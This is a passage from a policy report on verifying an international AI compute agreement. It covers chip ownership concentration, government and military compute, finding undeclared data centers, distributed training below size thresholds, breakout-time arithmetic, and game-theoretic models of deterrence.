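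Private ownership still has some value to a verifier because a private company needs accurate records to run its business. ByteDance has to know how many chips it can rent out and how much they earn. The operators of a public computing center that a city built to attract industry may care less whether its chips are installed and in use.

State ownership also does not always mean secrecy. All three telecom operators have listed companies that publish audited accounts. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also publish audited accounts, but ByteDance is not listed. A verifier should ask separately who owns the chips, who can give orders about them and who publishes independently checked figures.

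### Government compute outside China

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the public sector's share of the performance of known AI supercomputers fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose to about 80%. The dataset includes only machines that someone has disclosed or discovered, so it probably understates how much compute governments have.

Scientific machines are usually the easiest to count because laboratories tend to publish their size. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about equal to an H100, and could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 53 days at the speed assumed earlier. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips of similar speed and could complete the same run in a week. Its main purpose is classified work on nuclear weapons, so a rival that knows how many chips it has would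 still have great difficulty getting an inspector inside.

Military and intelligence sites are harder to count. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) has separate columns for countries' scientific supercomputers, private clusters and commercial cloud regions, but none for military or intelligence data centers.

Some of this compute belongs to hyperscalers. Amazon has run a separate cloud region for top-secret US intelligence work since 2014, and other cloud companies offer similar services. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for US government customers, spread across top-secret, secret and less sensitive regions. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, that would be about 1.1 million H100e, or 45% of Amazon's fleet at the end of 2025. However, not all of the capacity will be used for AI chips, and some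 will handle unclassified work.

Chips in a classified region can count toward the hyperscalers' 71% share and still be unavailable to a verifier. Amazon knows how many there are and Nvidia may have sold them, but secrecy rules could prevent either company from telling a foreign inspector where they went. A few companies may therefore hold most AI compute without being able to report on all their chips.

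"Sovereign AI" projects are less of a problem for verification than the name implies. They accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, or roughly $30 billion. At the price of Nvidia's GB200 systems, that would buy about 1.5 million H100e, more than China's official stock. But companies own most of these projects, and Nvidia has said that the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Their chips should appear in Nvidia's records and in the registers of neoclouds.

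*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion including planned investment. Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common, although nearly all the supercomputers were public or mixed. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with AI uses, the shares were 27% and 56%. A verifier could therefore get records for much of this compute from American companies, if the host governments agreed. The owner's register would not show whether a government had a right to take over the chips in an emergency, so the verifier would also need to see the contracts.

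### What a verifier loses when the owner is a state

Investors, lenders, auditors and tax authorities want to know what a company owns, while a ministry mostly answers to other parts of the same government. The ministry's accounts may not be good enough for a chip balance even if nobody is hiding anything. The US Defense Department failed every one of its annual audits from 2018 to 2025, partly because it could not fully account for its property. A verifier also cannot compare a military data center's chips with its rental income, because the data center has no paying customers.

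Secrecy laws can also stop people from confirming what the records show. Procurement notices sometimes reveal purchases by public bodies, as they did for the Chinese universities, but governments don't publish notices for secret purchases.

The third loss is the seller's independent record. When the Pentagon buys Nvidia chips, or a Chinese university buys smuggled ones, a foreign or commercial supplier has usually recorded the first sale. Huawei's chips may never appear in a foreign company's records. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's dependence on foreign AI chips fell from 90% in 2021 to less than 60% in 2025 and could fall to 25% within about five years. As that dependence falls, a growing share of China's chips will have no outside record.

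Records of memory deliveries might provide a partial substitute for a while. Epoch AI thinks the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output in 2026, so these records could put an upper bound on the number of chips it made. But Chinese memory makers are increasing production, and the largest, CXMT, is roughly half owned by entities linked to the government. Once Huawei can get all its memory in China, the records will also be under Chinese control.

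### Special rules for sensitive sites

The MIRI draft's rules would apply to all clusters above 16 H100e, with no exemption for government chips, but the register need not be public. As a precedent, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the START I nuclear treaty of 1991, which included a classified agreement to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of declared weapons.

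The draft also provides for classified training data. Inspectors could examine the data under supervision, with a log of everything they opened, but could not take data or storage devices out of the building. The agreement's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The United States and China could each veto any such exception, so neither could exempt its own military without the other's consent.

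A less intrusive option is to let inspectors only count the hardware. Wasil and colleagues point to nuclear treaties that allowed a limited number of highly structured inspections, in which inspectors confirmed how many warheads a missile carried. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. At a military data center, the host could shut down a few randomly chosen racks and hide everything except the chips and their serial numbers. Inspectors would learn nothing about the software, but they could not use cryptographic identity checks, which require the chips to be running, so they would need to look closely for replicas.

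Another option is to move the chips somewhere less sensitive. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible, within one to two years, to keep AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities. Armed forces may object that their most secret data is safest on their own bases. For new buildings, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the design for hidden rooms, a practice adapted from nuclear inspections. If inspectors did this before the classified equipment arrived, they would see less of what the host wants to protect.

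Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters and expects even those to take time. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the IAEA agreed on its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Companies can resist inspections too. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

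Governments may therefore insist on exempting some sites altogether. Nuclear safeguards include such an exemption, which lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine's reactor. The country must tell the IAEA how much material it withdraws, but it need not reveal classified details of how it uses the material. Critics have long called this a loophole, because the material could also be used in a bomb.

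An exemption for AI chips would raise the same objection, because any missing chip could be at the exempt site. The verifier could still work out a maximum for the exempt stock if it had reliable delivery records:

exempt chips ≤ chips delivered − chips destroyed − chips counted at open sites

Suppose a country received 1,000,000 chips, destroyed 20,000 under supervision and showed inspectors 930,000. It could have at most 50,000 at exempt sites. That limit is useful, but 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days, and the verifier would not know how the country was using them.

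The calculation depends on an accurate delivery figure. If Huawei left 5% of its chips out of its production records and the government put them in an exempt site, both the delivery figure and the maximum would be 35,000 H100e too low. An exemption is therefore riskier in a country that makes its own chips, as the United States already does to some extent and China increasingly will.

A small fixed allowance of chips might be tolerable if inspectors could count the chips as they went in and watch every entrance afterward. A thousand H100s would take about 290 days to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they could complete a banned run in 29 days. Armed forces that use AI widely would probably want far more than 1,000 chips under either rule.

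## Small, scattered and undeclared clusters

A verifier with complete records from the hyperscalers and access to every state-owned site would still need to count the chips owned by smaller cloud companies, manufacturers, universities and resellers. Most of these owners have little reason to hide anything, but there are many of them and nobody has a full list.

### Who the smaller owners are

Neoclouds probably own the largest share of the Nvidia chips not held by the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI or Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data suggests that this share may be a majority. CoreWeave is much larger than the other neoclouds, and has cited a third-party estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European ones combined. CoreWeave has a commercial interest in that claim, and Epoch AI does not say what the estimate measured, but Epoch AI's own quick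 review also found no close rival.

Other companies buy chips for their own products. Tesla uses its 120,000 H100e mainly to train driving software. Most such fleets are smaller than Tesla's. Air Street Press lists 24,000 Nvidia chips at the cloud company Voltage Park, 13,800 at a French site belonging to the AI developer Mistral, 10,000 at Deutsche Telekom in Munich, and about 1,000 each at E2E Networks in India and SK Telecom in South Korea.

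Chips in public laboratories are easier to count. Air Street Press treats its figures for national supercomputers as exact and its figures for large private fleets as estimates. Resellers' chips are the hardest to count, because resellers may hold them for only a few weeks and chips boxed in a warehouse use no electricity.

Large companies can have small sites too. xAI reportedly built a data center in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs. Epoch AI mentions the site but leaves it out of its estimate for the company. An incomplete declaration from a well-known owner could omit as many chips as an entire neocloud has.

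### How much they hold

Subtracting the owners that Epoch AI estimates separately from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 gives the size of the remainder, in millions of H100e:

20 − 14.2 (hyperscalers) − 0.85 (CoreWeave) − 0.55 (xAI) − 1.16 (Chinese companies' official purchases) ≈ 3.2

That is 16% of the total. The 3.3 million given earlier used a rounder figure for China. Subtracting Tesla's 120,000 H100e and the median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips leaves about 2.5 million. With the ends of the 90% interval for smuggling, the remainder ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 million.

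The true uncertainty is larger, because the remainder is calculated by subtraction, and small errors in the larger figures can change it substantially. If Epoch AI had overestimated the hyperscalers' chips by 5%, another 710,000 H100e would belong in the remainder, making it 22% larger. Combining the published intervals would not reliably measure this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that errors in different owners' figures may be correlated, since an error in Nvidia's total sales affects all of them.

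The dataset omits some chips. Including those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves would raise the hyperscalers' share without changing the absolute size of the remainder. Including chips from start-ups such as Cerebras would probably make the remainder larger, though Epoch AI thinks its five chip categories cover the vast majority of dedicated AI compute.

### How many owners a government would have to reach

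The table adds owners roughly in order of size. It assumes that the 15 neoclouds behind CoreWeave together hold as much compute as CoreWeave, the most they could have if the third-party estimate is right and refers to compute.

| Owners added | Companies so far | Share of AI compute | Compute still outside (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 5 | 71% | 5.8 million |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 7 | 78% | 4.4 million |
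| Tesla | 8 | 79% | 4.3 million |
| Next 15 American and European neoclouds | 23 | up to 83% | at least 3.4 million |
| All Chinese companies, official purchases | unknown | up to 89% | at least 2.3 million |

Reaching 80% would take another 280,000 H100e after counting Tesla. If the 15 neoclouds together hold as much as CoreWeave, the five largest must have at least 280,000, so 13 companies would be enough. If the 15 hold half as much as CoreWeave, it could take ten of them, or 18 companies in all. A single large Chinese owner such as ByteDance might also hold enough to reach 80%. In each case, one office could deal with all the companies.

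Getting to 90% is much harder. Even with every owner in the table, a government would still need to cover at least 270,000 H100e held by owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. If those owners had 5,000 H100e each, it would need to cover 54 of them, in addition to the 23 companies and however many owners there are in China. The total could easily exceed a hundred, and many would be outside the reach of American law.

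Raising coverage from 90% to 99% would mean counting the chips of 1,800 more owners, assuming they hold an average of 1,000 H100e each. Only 200,000 H100e could then remain uncounted. Registering honest owners might not be enough to reach that level, because the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips is 290,000 H100e. Some of those chips may belong to large Chinese companies that would declare them under an agreement, but somebody would have to find any that were not declared.

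### How easy sites of different sizes are to find

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, gives rough judgments of how hard it would be to find data centers of different sizes and rates the methods a foreign verifier could use. The table combines these judgments and ratings and adds the power each site would need at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per H100, excluding cooling.

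| H100s at the site | Power | How easy to find | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 147 MW | Easy | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Probably easy | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Unclear | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | Difficult below this size | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |

These are expert judgments, not measured detection rates, but the power figures make the general pattern believable. A site that draws 147 megawatts needs its own substation, while a large hospital can draw 1.5 megawatts. For the smaller sites, the MIRI draft relies on sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and black-market monitoring.

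Electricity use can also lead inspectors to the wrong building. The draft suggests checking sites with unusually high consumption, which would include every aluminum smelter. Heat can be misleading too. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal satellite image that clearly shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, but Bitcoin mines use chips that can't train AI models. An analyst would need other evidence to tell a mine from an AI data center.

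### What satellite surveys have shown

Epoch AI's database of large data centers, *AI Data Centers*, is probably the best public test of how much outsiders can find. It listed 75 sites in August 2026. By December 3, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, according to the project's *Methodology*.

If hyperscalers still own about 71% of AI compute, the central estimate implies that the database is missing many of their sites as well as those of smaller owners.

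But the 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI chose to put the largest sites first and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency would also have better images and more staff. However, many of the sites in the database were not hard to find, since Epoch AI's search often starts with a news report or a company announcement.

Analysts then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. An Epoch AI researcher told 404 Media that cooling is especially useful because it indicates how much power a site uses. The analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert that into computing power based on the chips the owner probably bought.

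At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140. That is precise enough to decide whether to send inspectors, but far too imprecise to replace a chip count.

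Epoch AI says that the sites below 100 megawatts it has missed could add up to a significant amount of compute. A site just below 100 megawatts could hold about 86,000 H100e, at the 864 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate Abilene. That is far above the 10,000 H100e at which the MIRI draft and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site findable. Both views can be right, because a site may be visible in a satellite image that nobody has examined.

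Satellites are more clearly useful for checking sites that someone has already found. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of xAI's Colossus and a data center in the United Arab Emirates with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies at both. Thermal images can show when a building starts running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's 3.5-meter-resolution images often reveal this days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu sells the images, so an independent test would be more convincing.

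No one seems to have published a blind test in which analysts search a region for data centers and then compare their results with a complete list. Governments could run one in Europe, using the energy reports that most data centers there already have to file. The test would give a detection rate for each size of site, but it would overstate the chance of finding a deliberately hidden site, because the European operators had no reason to hide theirs.

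Without a complete list, a verifier could compare two separate searches. If one finds 60 mid-sized sites, the other finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two searches found 80 different sites, so about 20 would be missing. This estimate assumes that a site one team misses is no harder than average for the other team to find. Hidden sites are likely to be hard for both teams to find, so the real number missing would probably be higher.

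### Training across several sites

A rule based on the size of each site works only if a developer can't do the same work at many smaller ones. Fifty exempt sites with 200 chips each have 10,000 chips in total. Slow links between sites make these chips less useful than 10,000 in one building, but this disadvantage has been shrinking as researchers find ways for sites to communicate less often.

Large companies already train models across several of their own data centers. Google did so for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta for the same purpose. These projects don't weaken a size threshold much, because each site on its own would exceed almost any proposed limit.

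Training on small clusters connected by the ordinary internet matters more for a threshold, and it is still far behind the frontier. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), using up to 112 H100s on three continents. It trained the model on a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. In March 2026 a project called Covenant reported a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual approximation for the compute in such a run is six operations per parameter per token:

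6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used, but only about a thousandth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The eightfold increase took about 16 months. Frontier training compute would have grown about sixfold in that time at its long-run pace of doubling every six months, so these two runs give little sign that the gap is closing quickly.

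The Covenant run used about half the compute at which the MIRI draft would ban training, and 48 times the level at which the draft would require approval. Small, scattered clusters would therefore already matter for the MIRI draft, though they would not yet matter much for an agreement that banned only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning also needs less communication between machines than pretraining does. The model learns from the results of many attempts at a task, and separate machines can generate those attempts with little contact. Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model released in May 2025. A size threshold based on how hard it is to split up pretraining might therefore be too high for later stages of training.

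A threshold also needs a definition of a site. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Three buildings with 4,000 chips each could count as one site of 12,000 chips or as three sites that each fall below a 10,000-chip limit. The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by treating machines that work together over a network as one cluster. But to apply that rule, a verifier has to know about all the machines, which again requires a register of smaller owners.

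### Registering neoclouds and tracking resale

Registering the larger neoclouds would be the cheapest improvement, because they already keep track of the chips they rent out. A neocloud with 10,000 H100s has about $310 million of chips at 2025 prices, so a few compliance staff would be a small expense. Customers would barely notice a register that covered only hardware.

The register would be least reliable where smuggling is most common. Epoch AI thinks that most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. A government would have to check these companies' entries against delivery records and inspect some of their sites.

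A register would also go out of date unless it was updated when chips changed owners. If the five hyperscalers sold 5% of their stock, 710,000 H100e would have new owners. Reporting each sale would be routine for a large cloud company but more of a nuisance for a university laboratory that buys one used server. A rule limited to data-center chips would at least exempt people who buy graphics cards for games.

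Repairs need records too, because someone can write off a broken chip, fix it and use it again. The MIRI draft suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. It also proposes compensating small owners who move working chips to monitored sites, and rates such programs as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Payment makes honest owners more willing to come forward, but it presumably wouldn't persuade a developer planning a secret project.

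### Lower thresholds and challenge inspections

Lowering the reporting threshold adds many owners but relatively few chips. Suppose 100 clusters outside the hyperscalers are larger than 10,000 H100e, and the number of clusters above a given size rises fivefold each time that size falls tenfold. This is a Pareto distribution, the same general pattern that the MIRI draft assumes, but the numbers are only illustrative.

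| Size of cluster (H100e) | Clusters | Total compute (H100e) | Clusters per 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 400 | 1.2 million | 0.3 |
| 100–1,000 | 2,000 | 580,000 | 3.4 |
| 16–100 | 6,500 | 250,000 | 26 |

In this example, inspecting the smallest group would take nearly 80 times as many visits per chip as inspecting the largest. A reasonable compromise might be to register clusters of every covered size but inspect the small ones only at random or when there is reason for suspicion.

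Most owners of small clusters could tolerate registration alone. A hospital with 64 H100s could fill in a form once a quarter. The MIRI draft would also require the hospital to move its chips to a monitored facility, which is a much larger burden because it might have to send patient data off-site and depend on an outside connection. The draft's case for this burden is stronger if scattered chips can be combined for a banned training run, and weaker if the training limit is far above what those chips could do.

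Challenge inspections put little burden on most owners but a heavy one on the few that a verifier suspects. The number of false alarms could be large. Suppose a country has 20,000 large industrial buildings and ten of them contain hidden clusters. If a survey identifies 80% of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings, it finds eight clusters and raises about 400 false alarms. Inspectors would disturb about 50 innocent businesses for each cluster they found.

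Delivery records and whistleblowers could shorten that list before anyone visited. A flagged warehouse whose owner has also received unexplained server shipments deserves a visit more than one that only uses a lot of electricity. American inspectors would probably need a warrant if a private building's owner refused entry, so an agreement would have to provide for a quick court decision. The agreement would also need something like the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access, since a rival government could otherwise use challenge inspections to look inside factories that have nothing to do with AI.

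## What concentration does to breakout time, and whether it would last

Even if every hidden cluster were found, millions of declared chips would still be usable. A few companies own most of them, which makes them easier to count but would also make them easier to use for forbidden training. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. A government that wanted to use those chips to break an agreement would need only Google's cooperation, rather than having to collect chips from hundreds of owners as it would if ownership were dispersed.

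Counting chips can shorten detection time, because a verifier who knows what should be in each building will notice sooner when chips are missing. But counting does not change breakout time, because the stock of chips stays the same.

### How long a forbidden run would take

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose that each H100e performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly the speed that the MIRI draft assumes. This is 2.5 times the speed in most of the earlier examples, so it is a cautious assumption for a verifier. The length of the run is

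time = total FLOP / (number of H100e × 10¹⁵ per second)

| H100e in the run | Stock of about this size | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Google's whole fleet | 28 hours |
| 1.16 million | Chinese companies' official purchases | 5 days |
| 510,000 | Stargate Abilene in March 2026 | 11 days |
| 100,000 | A very large single site | 58 days |
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find | 19 months |
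| 1,000 | A small cloud company | 16 years |

In practice, Google could not finish in 28 hours, because its chips are spread across many data centers with slow links between them. Training also proceeds in steps that depend on one another, so beyond some point extra chips barely speed it up. The 11 days for Abilene, where the chips are on one campus, are probably closer to the practical minimum.

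The arithmetic also leaves out failed runs and research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 1 million H100e in 2025. Half of it, running all year at the assumed speed, could have performed 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 30 times the run in the table. A violator who had to repeat that much work on 100,000 hidden chips would need five years. A company that had done its experiments before the agreement began would need only the final run, so the table applies best to former frontier developers.

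Better algorithms would shorten breakout times. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another invention with the same effect would let 100,000 chips do the equivalent of the 58-day run in eight days, and a verifier might have no warning.

If a developer had already trained a model that was dangerous to use, a violator might need only a copy of it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. Counting chips would then help only if the count included very small clusters. Barnett, a MIRI researcher who also worked on the draft agreement, considers it an unsolved problem to prove that someone has deleted every copy of a model.

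### How large a missed stock matters

The same formula can tell a verifier how many chips it can afford to miss. If T is the time it needs to detect a violation and respond, the hidden stock that could just finish a forbidden run in that time is

number of H100e = total FLOP / (10¹⁵ per second × T)

| Forbidden run | T = 1 month | T = 3 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 380 | 130 | 32 |
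| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,800 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 190,000 | 63,000 | 16,000 |

If an agreement banned runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the parties could detect and stop one within three months, they could tolerate a hidden cluster of somewhat less than 63,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. If the ban were at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, they could miss only about 130 chips, or 16 ordinary servers, in the same three months. Company records might be good enough for the higher limit, at least in countries where a few companies own nearly all the chips, but they would not be good enough for the lower one.

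These numbers apply to chips that can work together. Even the low estimate for smuggled chips, 290,000 H100e, is larger than any number in the table, but those chips seem to be spread among many small buyers. A verifier should worry most about the largest group of chips that one party could combine.

The tolerable number also falls as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 3, the figure of 16,000 chips in the bottom right of the table falls to about 1,800 after two years. At a factor of 60, it falls to about four, and no registry could keep up with that decline.

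Some researchers worry less about a small hidden stock of compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a proposal called Plan A. In one branch, a secret project has about 500,000 H100e while the world has about 200 million. *AI 2040* predicts that the project would progress slowly because it has such a small share of the world's compute. By the formula above, though, the project could repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 12 days.

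If an agreement bans training runs above a fixed size, the number of chips a cheater has hidden determines how soon it can complete one. If permitted research keeps advancing elsewhere, the cheater also has to outpace that research, so its share of the world's compute matters too.

### How the parties' margins differ

Seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) own about 78% of the world's counted AI compute, while Chinese companies' official purchases make up 5 to 6%. If each side could somehow pool all of these chips, the Americans would finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about nine hours and the Chinese in five days. Annual or even weekly inspections would be too slow for either. For a run 100 times as large, the times would be 37 days and 16 months, which is a real difference. Counting smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers would bring China's stock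 to about 2 million H100e and its time for the larger run down to about nine and a half months. (Many of China's chips are slower and scattered, so the true gap is probably wider.)

If a verifier's count missed 1% of the seven American companies' chips, the missing 156,000 H100e could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 37 days. One percent of China's official stock would take 16 months to complete the same run. An agreement that allowed both sides the same percentage error would therefore give the United States far more room to cheat, and China would have good reason to ask for a limit set as a fixed amount of compute, equal for both sides.

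Verification alone does not close this gap. A perfect count would only confirm to Beijing that American companies have about 13 times as much compute, and if the agreement collapsed, each side would still have its own chips. American officials could reply that their lead in AI is much smaller than their lead in chips. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

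The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, rejects the whole approach. It argues that the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control suits weapons, not a general-purpose capability like AI. In its view, countries compete over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent, and China gains if everyone else slows down. This is a weak objection to verification, because chips are one of those inputs and inspectors can count them. It is a better objection to limits, because a limit on chips would most constrain the side that has the most of them.

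### How growth shortens the time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development but keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas at first and has less to copy as the gap closes. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would still start six months behind, but it would have far more chips and could catch up in 5.7 months.

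The leader has to notice the violation and restart within that time. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating without an answer and 1.0 from an open race. If a country that cheats has a probability p of being found out in time, its expected payoff is

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This falls below 2.5 once p is above about 32%. As catch-up time shrinks, the parties have to spend more on monitoring to keep p that high, and eventually the cost outweighs the benefit of cooperating. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while a two-month delay in restarting shortens it to 10.9 months.

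Commercial concentration should make monitoring cheaper because there are fewer owners to inspect. But if it also makes a secret advance faster, the parties have less time to respond. In the model, the cost of deterrence is proportional to the price of monitoring divided by the response time, so halving both would leave that cost unchanged.

The general pattern is more believable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and assumed how long the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated. Deterrence at 32% means that a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which would be alarming if the result were a dangerous AI. In the main example, the follower overtakes the leader but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, so the follower's cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

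In the model, equal stocks of compute could also make an agreement harder to keep. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is a problem for the idea of offering China better chips in exchange for inspections, because the chips would shorten breakout time even as the inspections shortened detection time.

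### What caps and shutdown powers would add

A cap on the number of chips would lengthen breakout time directly. But to make the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run take six months, a party could have no more than about 32,000 H100e in total. Google owns more than 150 times as many. A cap that low would end most commercial use of AI, including uses that no one wants to forbid.

The MIRI draft considers going further and decommissioning all existing AI chips along with the supply chain. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. The draft keeps the chips because its authors want people to keep using today's models and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

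Limiting the growth of compute is less drastic. In Gan's model, the response time shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing both stocks of compute would keep it at 12 months or more. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would last only 10.9 months. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan would rely mainly on heavily limiting the supply of compute, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

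Chip factories matter more than chips over that length of time. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that an AI chip typically stays in use for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. It warns that a country could join a treaty, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

Shutting chips down would leave the stock intact but make it unavailable. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort once every chip is in a controlled facility, because the operator can cut power to the whole site from a single point. Concentration makes shutdown easier but doesn't help if the operator's own government wants the power kept on. Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility and leave sovereignty aside.

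Shutting down chips also lengthens breakout time only by as long as it takes to turn them back on. That may be a few hours if someone merely has to close a switch. If inspectors had removed power equipment that takes six months to replace, a fleet like Google's would need six months of repairs before a run of a few days, and other governments would have that time to notice the repairs.

Plan A would place each side's newest computers where the other side could reach them, so a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose them. This would deter a violator more than counting chips would, but governments would have to make some of their most valuable equipment vulnerable to a rival.

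### Whether the chips would stay in a few companies' hands

A verifier that relied on commercial concentration would need it to last as long as the agreement. The hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose from 63% to 71% in two years, which is encouraging. They buy in bulk at a discount, and few others can match their spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion for 2026, or roughly 2% of US economic output.

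In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and already consumed most of their operating profits. It saw no guarantee that rapid growth would continue after 2026.

There were also early signs that compute was becoming less concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said that data-center customers other than the hyperscalers led growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, and Nvidia's figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

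Even a small drop in the hyperscalers' share would matter because the stock of compute is growing so fast. Suppose the stock triples from 20 million to 60 million H100e, and the five hyperscalers get 60% of the new chips. Their share would fall only from 71% to 64%, but the compute outside their fleets would rise from 5.8 million to almost 22 million H100e. Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is already growing rapidly, though most chips are still in the United States.

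AI developers are also starting to own more of the chips they use. xAI already owned most of its compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has ordered its own TPUs. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so it could plausibly afford to own a large fleet too. This spread of ownership would do little harm to verification. If OpenAI bought 1 million H100e instead of renting them, the verifier would have to deal with one more well-known company.

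Selling TPUs to outside customers could help verification, because each sale to a company such as Anthropic gives inspectors a buyer's records to compare with Google's. The benefit would disappear if the chips then passed to hundreds of small owners, as many Nvidia chips have.

Monitoring could drive chips away from the companies that are easiest to watch. If an agreement covered only hyperscalers, a customer who disliked being monitored could rent from a smaller company or buy its own hardware. Most customers probably wouldn't bother. But 10,000 H100s would cost less than 1% of OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026, so a large developer that wanted to avoid monitoring could easily afford them. Rules that apply to every cluster above a certain size, whoever owns it, would remove most of this incentive.

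Governments may do the same on a larger scale. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile unmonitored chips before it took effect, so a long public negotiation could scatter the stock it was meant to control. He thinks losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse, and widespread dispersal perhaps impossible to reverse. A hyperscaler can sell 50,000 used chips in one contract, but a government that wanted them back might have to find and negotiate with dozens of buyers.

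### The objection about corporate power
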